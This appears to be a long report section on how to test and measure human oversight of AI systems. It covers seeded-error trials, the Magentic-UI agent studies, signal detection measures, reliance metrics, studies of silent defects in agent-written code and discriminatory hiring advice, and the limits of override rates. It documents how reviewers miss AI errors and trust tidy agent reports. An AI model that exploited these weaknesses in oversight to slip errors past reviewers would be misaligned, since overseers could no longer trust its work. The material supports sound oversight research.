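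The pilot is the first test of overseers in their real job, and it has to last long enough for their habits to settle. Researchers often fail to study the users at this stage. *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure* reviewed six clinical evaluations and found that only one described the people who used the system. None reported whether the AI, the software or the users made errors.

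Some products can shorten or skip steps. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a review of AI that identifies anatomy during gallbladder surgery, argues that the closer an output is to an irreversible action, the stronger the evidence should be. By that standard, a tool that drafts interview invitations for a recruiter to edit could go straight from a short trial to a pilot, but a tool that rejects applicants should not.

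### What to repeat after a change

After a model update, the team can start testing without overseers by running the old and new versions on the same past cases, listing the negative flips and looking for what they have in common. The cases need known answers, because none of the automatic signals Sheng and Lu tested, such as the new model's confidence, reliably picked out negative flips across tasks and updates. If the flips share a feature, such as a regional accent, the team should tell the overseers and include cases with that feature in a new trial with seeded errors.

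The team should repeat the seeded-error trial when the interface changes, since moving a warning below the edge of the screen could undo a good result. Changes in staffing are easier to overlook because no developer is involved. If the number of hiring managers falls from six to four while the number of applicants stays the same, each manager has 50% more cases. The old trial is then a poor guide to how well managers catch errors at the new pace, and the team should rerun it with a third less time per case.

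Small changes can add up, so the team also needs a rule for when to retest without an obvious trigger. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* finds that existing frameworks don't specify when a warning sign from routine monitoring should lead to a formal re-evaluation. Until there is a standard rule, a team could retest every six months and whenever the override rate doubles or halves.

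### Three rounds of testing on Magentic-UI

Researchers at Microsoft and the University of Washington tested and revised Magentic-UI, an interface for an AI agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files, over several rounds. The user can edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and approve actions that cannot be undone. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people can check the agent's work. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who were familiar with AI agents.

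In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once with the existing interface, which showed a log of the agent's steps with summaries and screenshots. They had to order a pizza, list all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. One of nine completed pizza orders was wrong, as were five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve aquarium calculations. In six of the aquarium calculations, the agent couldn't find the price of a youth pass and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three found the correct answer. Participants complained that the log was long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final answer.

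Some also changed their minds about what they wanted. One noticed that a recipe was missing and decided that five out of six was enough. Such changes make errors harder to define in advance, so a team that seeds errors should choose ones that any overseer would reject.

The second study compared three shorter displays. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a citation display linked a written answer to screenshots, and a specification listed what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. The researchers prepared the displays by hand, a common way to test a design before building it. Eight participants had also taken part in the first study.

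| Display | Wrong answers caught | Average time for all answers | Average preference rank (1 is best) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flowchart | 39% | 391 s | 2.75 |
| Citation | 52% | 390 s | 2.17 |
| Specification | 65% | 525 s | 2.08 |

When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. The flowchart probably encouraged this because it showed the process but left out the details where it had gone wrong. However, each display was used with different tasks, so some of the gap between displays may be due to some errors being easier to catch. The percentages are also based on only 23 judgments per display, of which 9, 12 and 15 caught the wrong answer.

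For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full log and linked each requirement to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the old interface and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong. They had about five minutes per answer and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Old interface | New interface | Hedges' *g* | 95% interval for *g* |
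| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time per answer | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time when people caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when people missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Hedges' *g* expresses a difference between two averages relative to how much individual results vary:

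*g* = *J* × (*M*<sub>new</sub> − *M*<sub>old</sub>) / *s*

*M* stands for the averages, *s* for the typical standard deviation, and *J* for a correction slightly below 1 that accounts for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate effects. When people caught an error, they took an average of 41 seconds less with the new interface, and the standard deviation was about 62 seconds. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives −0.67, which the correction reduces to −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

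The interval for faster error finding includes zero, so the study doesn't establish that the new interface was faster, even if the estimated effect is large. The interval for confidence in missed errors only just excludes zero, so that effect is also uncertain.

The accuracy result is worse for oversight than it looks. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. Accuracy rose only because they wrongly rejected two correct answers with the old interface and none with the new one.

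A product team that measured only speed and satisfaction would have seen people find errors 15% faster and heard them praise the help with navigating the log. It would probably have released the new interface as an improvement in oversight. But people still missed 11 of the 24 errors, and their average confidence in those cases rose from just below the midpoint of the scale to above it. In a company where reviewers ask a colleague when they feel unsure, fewer of the missed errors might get a second look.

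A team could reasonably keep parts of the design to save time and reject fewer correct answers, but it couldn't claim that people catch more errors. The study could also have missed a moderate improvement, because with 24 wrong answers per interface, the margin of error on a catch rate of 54% is about 20 percentage points either way.

The new interface put a green tick beside each requirement marked complete in the agent's log, even if the log was wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these ticks raised confidence. A fourth study could therefore replace them with the words "the agent reports this as done" and count how often people open the evidence. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends tracking such behaviour, because heavy reliance with little checking can signal a problem that the usual measures miss.

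A working product would also need software to produce the highlights and lists that the researchers made by hand. That software will make mistakes of its own, so the team would have to test the interface again once the software is built.

### How people take part in development

*Exploring Human-in-the-Loop Themes in AI Application Development* (Suksakul, Kittichaikoonkij et al., 2026) examines how human judgment enters ordinary AI projects. The researchers analysed diaries by two engineers who had built a customer-support chatbot at a software company, and interviewed eight AI experts from universities and industry. They identified four themes: who has authority over the system, how teams refine it through repeated trials, how limited time and resources restrict them, and how people in different roles work together.

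The chatbot shows why repeated trials matter. Its first version drew answers from the company's manuals, but these often differed from how support staff solved problems. That version might well have passed a test against the manuals alone. The team rebuilt the chatbot around procedures that people had written, and gave support staff a web page where they could update topics and record questions it had failed to answer.

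Suksakul and colleagues found that human oversight was more recurring work throughout a project than a single checkpoint. People often negotiated who had authority as they went along, depending on expertise and the task. This flexibility may help a team during development, but it is risky after release, when overseers need to know in advance who can stop the system.

Automated measures and human judgment also conflicted. Human evaluation took a lot of time, so teams used it selectively, particularly when the automated results didn't match what they saw in operation. This means teams may not look closely when the automated results are misleading but nothing else seems wrong.

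The evidence covers only one chatbot. The engineers who built it wrote the diaries, which end with an internal trial and preparations for release, and the researchers recruited the experts through their own networks. The study therefore describes how some developers involve people, but it can't show how common these practices are or whether they improve oversight.

### When releases come faster than user studies

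A team that releases a new version every two weeks can't run a three-month pilot for each one. Gaube and colleagues list shorter development cycles among the reasons effective oversight is hard to design. Testing oversight in each cycle is hardest for companies that build on another firm's model, since they don't control when it changes.

Useful studies can be small. Twelve people took part in the third Magentic-UI study for an hour each, although preparation and analysis surely took much longer. Even five people can reveal an obvious flaw. If a third of users would overlook a warning, the chance that at least one of five will is 1 − (2/3)<sup>5</sup>, or 87%. Five people are too few to measure a catch rate precisely, but the team can tell that it should move the warning without a precise figure.

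A team could also spread the measurement over time. Suppose six hiring managers each spend 20 minutes a week judging 20 scores, five of which are wrong. This takes two hours of staff time a week and yields 30 judgments of wrong scores. If the managers' true catch rate is 80%, one week's result will usually fall within 14 points of it, and the combined result from four weeks will usually fall within about seven. The team has to keep changing the cases, or the managers will start to recognise them.

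Simulation is cheaper still. *SimClinician* (2025) proposes trying out interfaces on simulated clinicians first, because live studies with clinicians are expensive and need ethical approval. This can quickly expose a broken control or a confusing sequence of screens, so a team can use simulation to reject a design. Teams should not use it to approve a design, because it is weak evidence about human attention. Simulated clinicians don't get bored or start trusting a system after it performs well for a month unless somebody has programmed them to.

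*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) suggests applying the principles of clinical trials on a smaller scale where a full trial isn't feasible. High-risk features would first run in shadow mode. Features that directly influence users would go to a limited group, with careful monitoring and stopping criteria set in advance.

None of these tests fully replaces a trial with real overseers, so a team may have to slow down releases for the part of the product that needs one. It can update the colours and help pages every two weeks while keeping the scoring model on a version that has passed. Some updates can't wait, for instance if the old model has a security flaw or its supplier withdraws it. The team could then use the new version on fewer cases, have a second person check each case, and return to normal use only after the overseers have passed the seeded-error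 trial again.

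## Measuring oversight in controlled experiments

Researchers study oversight by having people review outputs whose correctness is already known, then comparing the reviewers' decisions with the right answers. A trial with seeded errors is a small version of this experiment. If two groups review the same outputs through different interfaces, researchers can see how the interface affects their decisions. The results are easy to misread, though, because people can catch more errors simply by rejecting more outputs, including correct ones.

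### Hits, misses and false alarms

An output is either wrong or correct, and the overseer either rejects or accepts it.

| | Overseer rejects | Overseer accepts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output is wrong | Hit | Miss |
| Output is correct | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

The hit rate, *H*, is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer rejects, and the false-alarm rate, *F*, is the share of correct outputs they reject. *H* means little without *F*, because an overseer who rejects every output without looking has a perfect hit rate.

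In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose analysing the two rates with signal detection theory. The theory separates *sensitivity* (how well people can tell wrong outputs from correct ones) from *response bias* (how ready they are to report an error given the evidence they perceive).

The theory assumes that every output looks wrong to the overseer to some degree. Wrong outputs tend to look worse than correct ones, but the two groups overlap. For example, a wrong "no bleed" output can look fine if the bleed is faint, and a correct one can look suspicious if there is a calcium deposit. The overseer rejects an output when it looks wrong enough to pass some threshold.

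In the basic model, the impressions from wrong and from correct outputs form two bell curves of equal width. Sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains. At a *d*′ of 0, the overseer can't tell the two kinds of output apart. Response bias, written *c*, is the distance from the midpoint between the curves to the overseer's threshold. A positive *c* means that the overseer is reluctant to reject, and a negative *c* means that the overseer rejects readily. Researchers calculate both from the two rates:

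*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* takes a proportion and gives the point on a standard bell curve that has that proportion of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the centre. For example, *z*(0.5) is 0, *z*(0.84) is about 1 and *z*(0.16) is about −1.

Separating *d*′ from *c* helps a team decide what to fix. Gaube and colleagues describe overseers as gathering cues until they have enough evidence to intervene, and note that the perceived downsides of intervening affect how they judge the evidence. Clearer images should therefore raise *d*′. Requiring a five-minute form for every override would probably raise *c*, so radiologists would let more errors through even though they could still detect them as well as before.

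### Two interfaces for the CT tool

Suppose the hospital's team tests two interfaces for its CT tool and gets these invented results.

| | Interface A | Interface B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hit rate, *H* | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| False-alarm rate, *F* | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| *z*(*H*) | 0.524 | 1.036 |
| *z*(*F*) | −1.282 | −0.674 |
| *d*′ | 1.81 | 1.71 |
| *c* | 0.38 | −0.18 |

B's users catch more errors only because they reject more results. They are no better than A's users at telling wrong results from correct ones, but a team that looked only at the hit rate would choose B. If A's users became more willing to reject results, until they also rejected a quarter of the correct ones, the model predicts that they would catch 87% of the wrong ones, slightly more than B's users do.

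The small gap in *d*′ is not a sound basis for a conclusion either. Even if each group judged 2,400 scans, 120 of them wrong, a gap of 0.1 could easily be due to chance, whereas the gap in *c* could not.

The hospital cares about the errors that remain after review. Suppose the tool is wrong on 5% of scans, every incorrect override causes an error, and every correct override fixes one.

| Share of all results | No review | Interface A | Interface B |
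| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong results left in place | 5% | 1.5% | 0.75% |
| Correct results spoiled | 0% | 9.5% | 23.75% |
| Total errors | 5% | 11% | 24.5% |

Review more than doubles the number of errors with A and increases it almost fivefold with B. Because there are 19 correct results for every wrong one, review reduces the total number of errors only if the hit rate is more than 19 times the false-alarm rate. With A, the hit rate is seven times the false-alarm rate.

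These totals treat all errors as equally harmful, which they rarely are. Review with A reduces total harm if letting a wrong result through is at least three times as bad as making a correct one wrong. B is better than A only if letting a wrong result through is more than 19 times as bad. That could be true of a missed bleed if a false alarm leads only to a second scan.

The requirement drafted earlier for this hospital was that radiologists correct at least 90% of the tool's wrong results and wrongly change no more than 2% of the correct ones. Those rates imply a *d*′ of 3.34 and a *c* of 0.39. The response bias is almost the same as with interface A, so radiologists would need much better evidence about which results are wrong, and telling them to be stricter or more lenient would not be enough to meet the requirement.

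The best threshold depends on how common errors are and how much harm each kind does. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the general formula. In a simplified form for oversight, the threshold that minimises expected harm is

*c*\* = (1/*d*′) × ln(*R* × *K*)

where *R* is the number of correct outputs for each wrong one, and *K* is the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. With interface A, 5% of results wrong and equal harms, *c*\* is 1.63. Radiologists at that threshold would reject 23% of the wrong results and 0.6% of the correct ones, and total errors would fall from 5% to 4.4%. If a miss were 19 times as harmful as a false alarm, *c*\* would be 0.

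Small trials need a correction. If a hiring manager rejects all eight wrong scores in a trial and none of the 32 correct ones, *z*(1) and *z*(0) are infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of wrong scores, then adds 0.5 to the number of false alarms and 1 to the number of correct scores. The manager's rates become 8.5/9 and 0.5/33, which give a *d*′ of 3.76. If the manager had missed one of the eight wrong scores, *d*′ would be 3.13. Because a single decision can change *d*′ this much, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends estimating sensitivity from several tasks.

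### A shift that accuracy does not reveal

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) used these measures to compare ways of presenting AI advice. They had 290 people judge whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked without AI. Others saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, either alone, with an explanation, or with a tool for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group could explore the evidence and its uncertainty but saw no recommendation.

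Overall accuracy and *d*′ did not differ significantly between the groups, but *c* did. All three groups that saw recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was present. The shift was largest, at 0.34, for people who also saw an explanation. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation had about the same threshold as those without AI, but took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation.

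Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias, though it may not have been harmful. People without AI were very reluctant to report a theme, with a *c* of about 1.16, so a lower threshold could have been closer to the best one. A "hit" in this experiment also meant finding a theme rather than catching an AI error. The result still matters for oversight, because an interface can change which mistakes people make without changing their accuracy.

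People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity but the same response bias as everyone else. The participants were members of the public with varying knowledge of word puzzles, so Benk and Miller go too far in concluding that experts are just as susceptible to the shift as novices.

### When people disagree about what counts as an error

Signal detection requires a right answer for every case. A later diagnosis can supply one for a head scan, but a right answer is harder to establish for fairness. Langer and colleagues say researchers must choose a standard for unfairness before they can count hits and misses.

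*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses an example from that work. A hiring program selects 30% of the female candidates and 40% of the male ones, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which signals unfairness by the provider's standard. But if there were ten women and ten men, the gap is one person. An overseer who lets the result stand has missed an error by the provider's standard, though someone else may consider the decision sensible. Laux and Ruschemeier ask whether the provider's interpretation binds the deployer's overseers at all.

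No system can satisfy every definition of fairness at once, so choosing a stricter standard does not solve the problem. A team can still measure detection against one stated definition, as long as it does not present the result as a measure of fairness in general.

### Measures of appropriate reliance

Many experiments test whether people rely on an AI when it is right and on themselves when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured this objectively and found no agreed measure. They distinguish reliance, which is behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude. A clerk may distrust a program but follow it anyway for lack of time to do anything else, so a questionnaire about trust can't show whether people catch errors.

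The simplest behavioural measure is how often people agree with the AI. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also counts how often they switch to its answer after disagreeing at first. Neither measure shows whether they were right to agree or switch. In a hypothetical experiment, a radiologist reads 100 scans and records a first opinion on each, then sees the program's answer and makes a final decision.

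| First opinion | Program's answer | Scans | Final decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | 60 | Right in all 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | Switches to the program's answer in 15 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | Keeps the right answer in 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | Wrong in all 8 |

The radiologist agrees with the program on 89 scans, which might look like healthy trust. But 14 of those 89 answers are wrong.

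*Explain To Decide* (2023) describes two measures that use only the cases where the person's first opinion and the AI's advice differ. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of a person's initial mistakes that they correct by following good advice, here 15 of 20, or 75%. *Relative self-reliance* is the share of initially correct answers that they keep despite bad advice, here 6 of 12, or 50%. These measures leave out the 60 scans on which the radiologist and the program were both right from the start, since agreement doesn't show that the radiologist can recognise good advice.

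They also leave out the eight scans on which both were wrong. That makes sense for studying how the advice changed people's minds, but an overseer must catch wrong outputs regardless of who else would have made the same mistake. When all the wrong outputs are counted, the radiologist missed 14 of 20. A team that tests oversight should therefore also report the ordinary hit and false-alarm rates.

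Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used the kind of multi-step procedure that relative measures require. Having people record an opinion before they see the AI's answer is also a forcing design that makes them accept fewer wrong answers, so an experiment with this step may overestimate how well people do in a job where the AI's answer is already on the screen.

### Comparing the person, the AI and the two together

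In the invented example, the radiologist's first opinions were right on 72 scans, the program was right on 80, and the two together were right on 81. The program helped the radiologist get nine more scans right. An organisation considering human oversight usually needs to know how much the radiologist added to the program, which in this case was one more correct answer.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07).

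The result depended strongly on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Where people were better, the combination outperformed both by an average of 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 relative to the AI alone. This is illustrated by two tasks from the same research group, which used the same experimental design and an AI that was right 73% of the time.

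| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. People judged the hotel reviews correctly 55% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, so they had little basis for deciding when to overrule the AI. Bainbridge's objection to monitoring applies to the hotel-review task but not much to the bird task.

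The type of task mattered too. The average was −0.27 for decisions between fixed options and 0.19 for tasks such as writing or drawing, though the gain on the latter could be due to chance. Showing an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

Those experiments mostly predate the wide use of generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, therefore built a system in which AI agents search for new experiments on generative AI, extract the results and update the averages. As of 26 October 2026 it covered 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18).

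People improved more when the AI gave an explanation, and people and AI together did better when they handled different parts of the task. These are associations across experiments that differ in many ways, so explanations may not have caused the larger improvement. The comparison with the AI alone uses only 171 of the 1,955 results. AI agents read the papers, and the researchers checked just 30 at each stage.

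The two analyses agree, which is good evidence that a person with the final say does not automatically improve on a capable AI. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the combinations in the earlier analysis, so most of them resembled oversight. The unfavourable case is likely to become more common as AI overtakes people at more tasks.

An average of this kind doesn't justify a hospital dropping its radiologists, because in both analyses more than 90% of the variation between results reflects real differences between experiments. Many experiments also count every mistake equally, so a person who introduces ten harmless errors and prevents one death lowers the average accuracy but may still be worth having. The analyses are still a strong reason to measure the AI alone in any trial of oversight, because a team that only compares people with and without AI would not notice if the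 people were making the AI's results worse.

### Thirty-six programmers and defects that passed the tests

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied oversight of a coding agent, a task in which a person can check a lot and still miss the error. They began by interviewing 12 regular users of generative AI. Several recalled accepting work without examining it and realising only when something went wrong.

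In the main experiment, 36 people aged 19 to 35 each completed six short programming tasks in Python. Most rated themselves as intermediate programmers. An agent wrote the code, and participants could read it, edit it, run it on their own examples or question the agent. They also had to run automatic checks and could not move on until the code passed. The researchers told them in advance that the checks covered only basic functionality.

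Every participant faced each of three situations twice. In one, the code was correct. In another, it had a *silent defect*, which broke a requirement but passed the checks. In the third, it had a visible failure, which the checks caught and a comment pointed out. One task was to add up gym members' charges, and in the silent-defect version, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example would not expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the code would return the charge instead of zero.

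Participants readily noticed the visible failures, which the set-up made almost certain. They fixed only 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a usable result. The rate ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so testing oversight with just one kind of seeded error could be misleading. It also rose with skill, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate and 57% for advanced programmers, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

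Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three aspects of oversight. *Perceived oversight* is how carefully and successfully people think they checked. *Behavioural oversight* is what they observably do, such as running a test. *Effective oversight* is whether they found and fixed the defect. The table compares tasks in which participants fixed the silent defect with tasks in which they didn't. Ratings are on a five-point scale.

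| Measure | Defect fixed | Defect not fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence in the final code, first round | 4.30 | 4.12 |
| Confidence in the final code, second round | 4.22 | 3.94 |
| Self-rated thoroughness | 4.14 | 3.49 |
| Time on the task | 10.8 min | 5.8 min |
| Share of the time without typing | 62% | 43% |

Participants' confidence gave almost no warning of defects. They rated it 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases in which they handed over defective code. An organisation that asked for a second opinion only when the reviewer felt unsure would have missed most of these cases.

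People's ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, but only when compared with each person's usual rating. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. People who always gave high ratings were not necessarily more careful than those who gave low ones. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably distinguish success from failure, and time without typing may mean either hard thinking or distraction.

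The researchers also traced how far each attempt got.

| Stage reached | Tasks out of 71 |
| --- | --- |
| Did something beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect in that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes. The largest loss came early, in 23 tasks where people did only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In five others, they misread evidence that was on the screen. An activity log would have recorded extra checking in nearly every task, so a company can't measure oversight by counting clicks or tests.

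After seeing their first-round results, participants fixed 51% of silent defects in the second round, up from 28% in the first. Their checks seemed better targeted, but suspicion may also have contributed. One participant said the earlier result had made them think "there might be a trap". Dissanayake and colleagues report no false-alarm rate for the tasks with correct code, so readers cannot calculate *d*′ or tell how much of the gain came from greater sensitivity.

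A visible failure may also have made people more alert for a while. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This would fit the idea that a single success restores trust, but the second group had only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

### Overseers who received discriminatory advice

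Discrimination is often harder to prove than a bug in refund code because it is visible only across many decisions, none of which is clearly wrong by itself. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of a study of this problem by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, with 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking in Italy and Germany.

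The researchers first had 528 members of the public act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work, and played a game in which they received money and chose how much to return, as a stand-in for repaying a loan. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI. The "generic" AI had gender and nationality among its inputs, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The "fair" AI used only age, education, income and an interview score.

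Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third had no AI, a third saw the fair AI's grades and a third saw the generic AI's. The professionals earned more when an applicant they chose did well. The researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The researchers estimated how much an applicant's gender or nationality changed the chance of being chosen when the other characteristics were the same, because no single choice in this set-up could be marked right or wrong.

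Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared but the preference for Germans remained. With the generic AI, the professionals discriminated against women and Italians. They followed the fair AI no more often than the discriminatory one.

They didn't follow either very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant much higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, so they earned no more than people without AI. Gaudeul and colleagues see this as aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias. But the advice still reversed the direction of gender discrimination. A low rate of agreement is therefore poor evidence that overseers judge independently.

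The professionals' own preferences also mattered, equally with and without AI. In 13 follow-up interviews, participants said they saw themselves as representing their employer and put its interests before their own view of fairness. They also asked for more guidance on when to override the AI.

The experiment gives strong evidence that a warning and a free choice do not prevent discrimination, but weaker evidence that overseers make no difference. People rejected the generic AI's advice so often that it would presumably have discriminated more if it had decided alone. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends replacing oversight by individuals with an integrated system, which would include monitoring outcomes and showing decision-makers data on their own possible biases. The findings support monitoring outcomes, because the pattern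 is clear across hundreds of pairs but can't be seen in a single one. The experiment did not test whether people change when they see data on their own possible biases.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people screen résumés for 16 occupations with simulated AI that preferred applicants of particular races. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that bias fell by 13% when participants first took an implicit association test, which is meant to reveal unconscious bias.

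### What laboratory tasks leave out

Researchers run these experiments in laboratories partly because real data are hard to get. According to HRD, Aylin Caliskan, the senior researcher on the résumé study, said that access to real hiring data is "almost impossible" because the data are so sensitive. In a laboratory, researchers also know the right answers and can change one thing at a time. But laboratory conditions differ from real oversight in ways that could make people look better or worse at it than they are at work.

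Errors are usually far more common in experiments than in ordinary use. The AI in Benk and Miller's study was wrong 30% of the time, and four of the six programs in *Looks Fine to Me* had a defect. Higher error rates make experiments practical to run. If 5% of outputs were wrong, a participant would have to review 400 to see 20 errors, which would take almost 27 hours at four minutes each.

Signal detection theory gives an estimate of how much this could matter. The table shows what an overseer with a *d*′ of 1.81 would do if they always used the threshold that produces the fewest total errors.

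| Share of outputs that are wrong | Best *c* | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 | 82% | 18% |
| 20% | 0.77 | 55% | 5% |
| 5% | 1.63 | 23% | 0.6% |

The overseer is equally good at recognising errors in every row, but catches a far smaller share of them when errors are rare, because most suspicious-looking outputs are then correct. Real people may adjust less than this, and should adjust less if misses are especially harmful. Even so, a team that measures an 82% hit rate in a trial where half the outputs are wrong has little reason to expect the same rate on the ward. The team should include some sessions with realistic error rates, even if they take longer.

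The stakes are also lower in experiments than in real work. One programmer in *Looks Fine to Me* said the tasks felt unimportant and so didn't seem worth more effort. A radiologist whose patient could die may check more carefully. But real jobs can also discourage checking, and Gaube and colleagues point to productivity targets that reward people for accepting outputs quickly. Experiments rarely include that pressure to work fast.

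Most participants in these experiments are not experts in the task. Only two of the 22 studies of reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed involved people with relevant expertise. Novices probably have lower sensitivity than professionals, as the results for beginner and advanced programmers suggest, so the experiments may underestimate what a trained overseer can do. Expertise may improve sensitivity more than it protects people from being swayed by advice. The Joint Research Centre's participants worked in the relevant professions and the discriminatory AI still influenced them, although their task, choosing strangers by how fast they add numbers, was not much like recruitment.

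An hour-long experiment also can't reproduce months of routine. People learn where a system tends to fail, which should raise their sensitivity, and they get used to it being right, which may make them slower to reject anything. Nobody can predict from a single session which effect will be stronger. In Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, testers' refusals of dangerous commands fell sharply within one coding session. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* improved between rounds only after seeing which of their solutions had failed, and few overseers get such feedback at work.

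Results may not carry over from one workplace to another, and Langer and colleagues note that reliable conclusions often require several studies. Experiments are most useful for comparing designs under the same conditions. If radiologists have much higher sensitivity (*d*′) with one interface than with another, that ranking is more likely to hold in the hospital than either interface's measured hit rate. A design that fails in a quiet room with alert volunteers and many errors to find is unlikely to do better on a night shift.

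## Measuring oversight in use and showing compliance

Researchers know which outputs are wrong in an experiment, but usually nobody knows this once a system is in use. The easiest thing to measure is then the *override rate*, the share of outputs that overseers reject or change, which software can log with almost no effort. But it is a poor guide to how many errors overseers catch.

### Why the override rate misleads

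Suppose the hospital adopts interface A, with which its radiologists catch 70% of the CT tool's wrong results and reject 10% of the correct ones. If the share of wrong results, *p*, is 5%, the override rate is

*O* = *p* × *H* + (1 − *p*) × *F* = 0.05 × 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.13

Radiologists who rejected 13% of results at random, without looking at the scans, would have the same override rate. With 240 scans a day, either group would override about 31 results. Of the day's 12 wrong results, the group rejecting at random would correct one or two, while the other group would correct eight.

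Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. If the rate falls from 13% to 11%, the tool may have improved, so that it is now wrong on fewer than 2% of scans. But the rate would also fall to 11% if the tool stayed the same and the radiologists began to catch only 30% of its errors.

A very low override rate is more informative, because overseers can't correct more errors than the number of results they override. The hit rate is therefore at most *O*/*p*. If the tool is wrong on 5% of scans and radiologists override 1% of its results, they catch at most one error in five. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing its work. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that frequent corrections don't necessarily mean good oversight, and recommends also examining the reasons for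 them, the time reviewers spend and individual cases.

### Four better measures

Organisations can learn more from the four measures below, though each has a cost and misses something.

| Measure | How the hospital would use it | Cost | Ethical problem | Blind spot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seeded errors | Mix past scans with known wrong results into the normal queue | Four minutes of reading per seeded scan | Real patients wait longer, and staff face tests without warning | Kinds of error that nobody thought to seed |
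| Blind second review | Have another radiologist read a random sample without seeing the first report or the tool's output | Four minutes per scan | The second reader may find a bleed too late to help | Mistakes that both readers make |
| Outcomes traced back | Link later diagnoses to the tool's output and the radiologist's decision | Staff time to link records, and months of waiting | Patients have already come to harm, and staff need access to their records | Harm that the hospital never hears about |
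| Time and effort | Log reading times and which images the radiologist opened | Very little | Staff may see it as surveillance | People can look for a long time without noticing anything |

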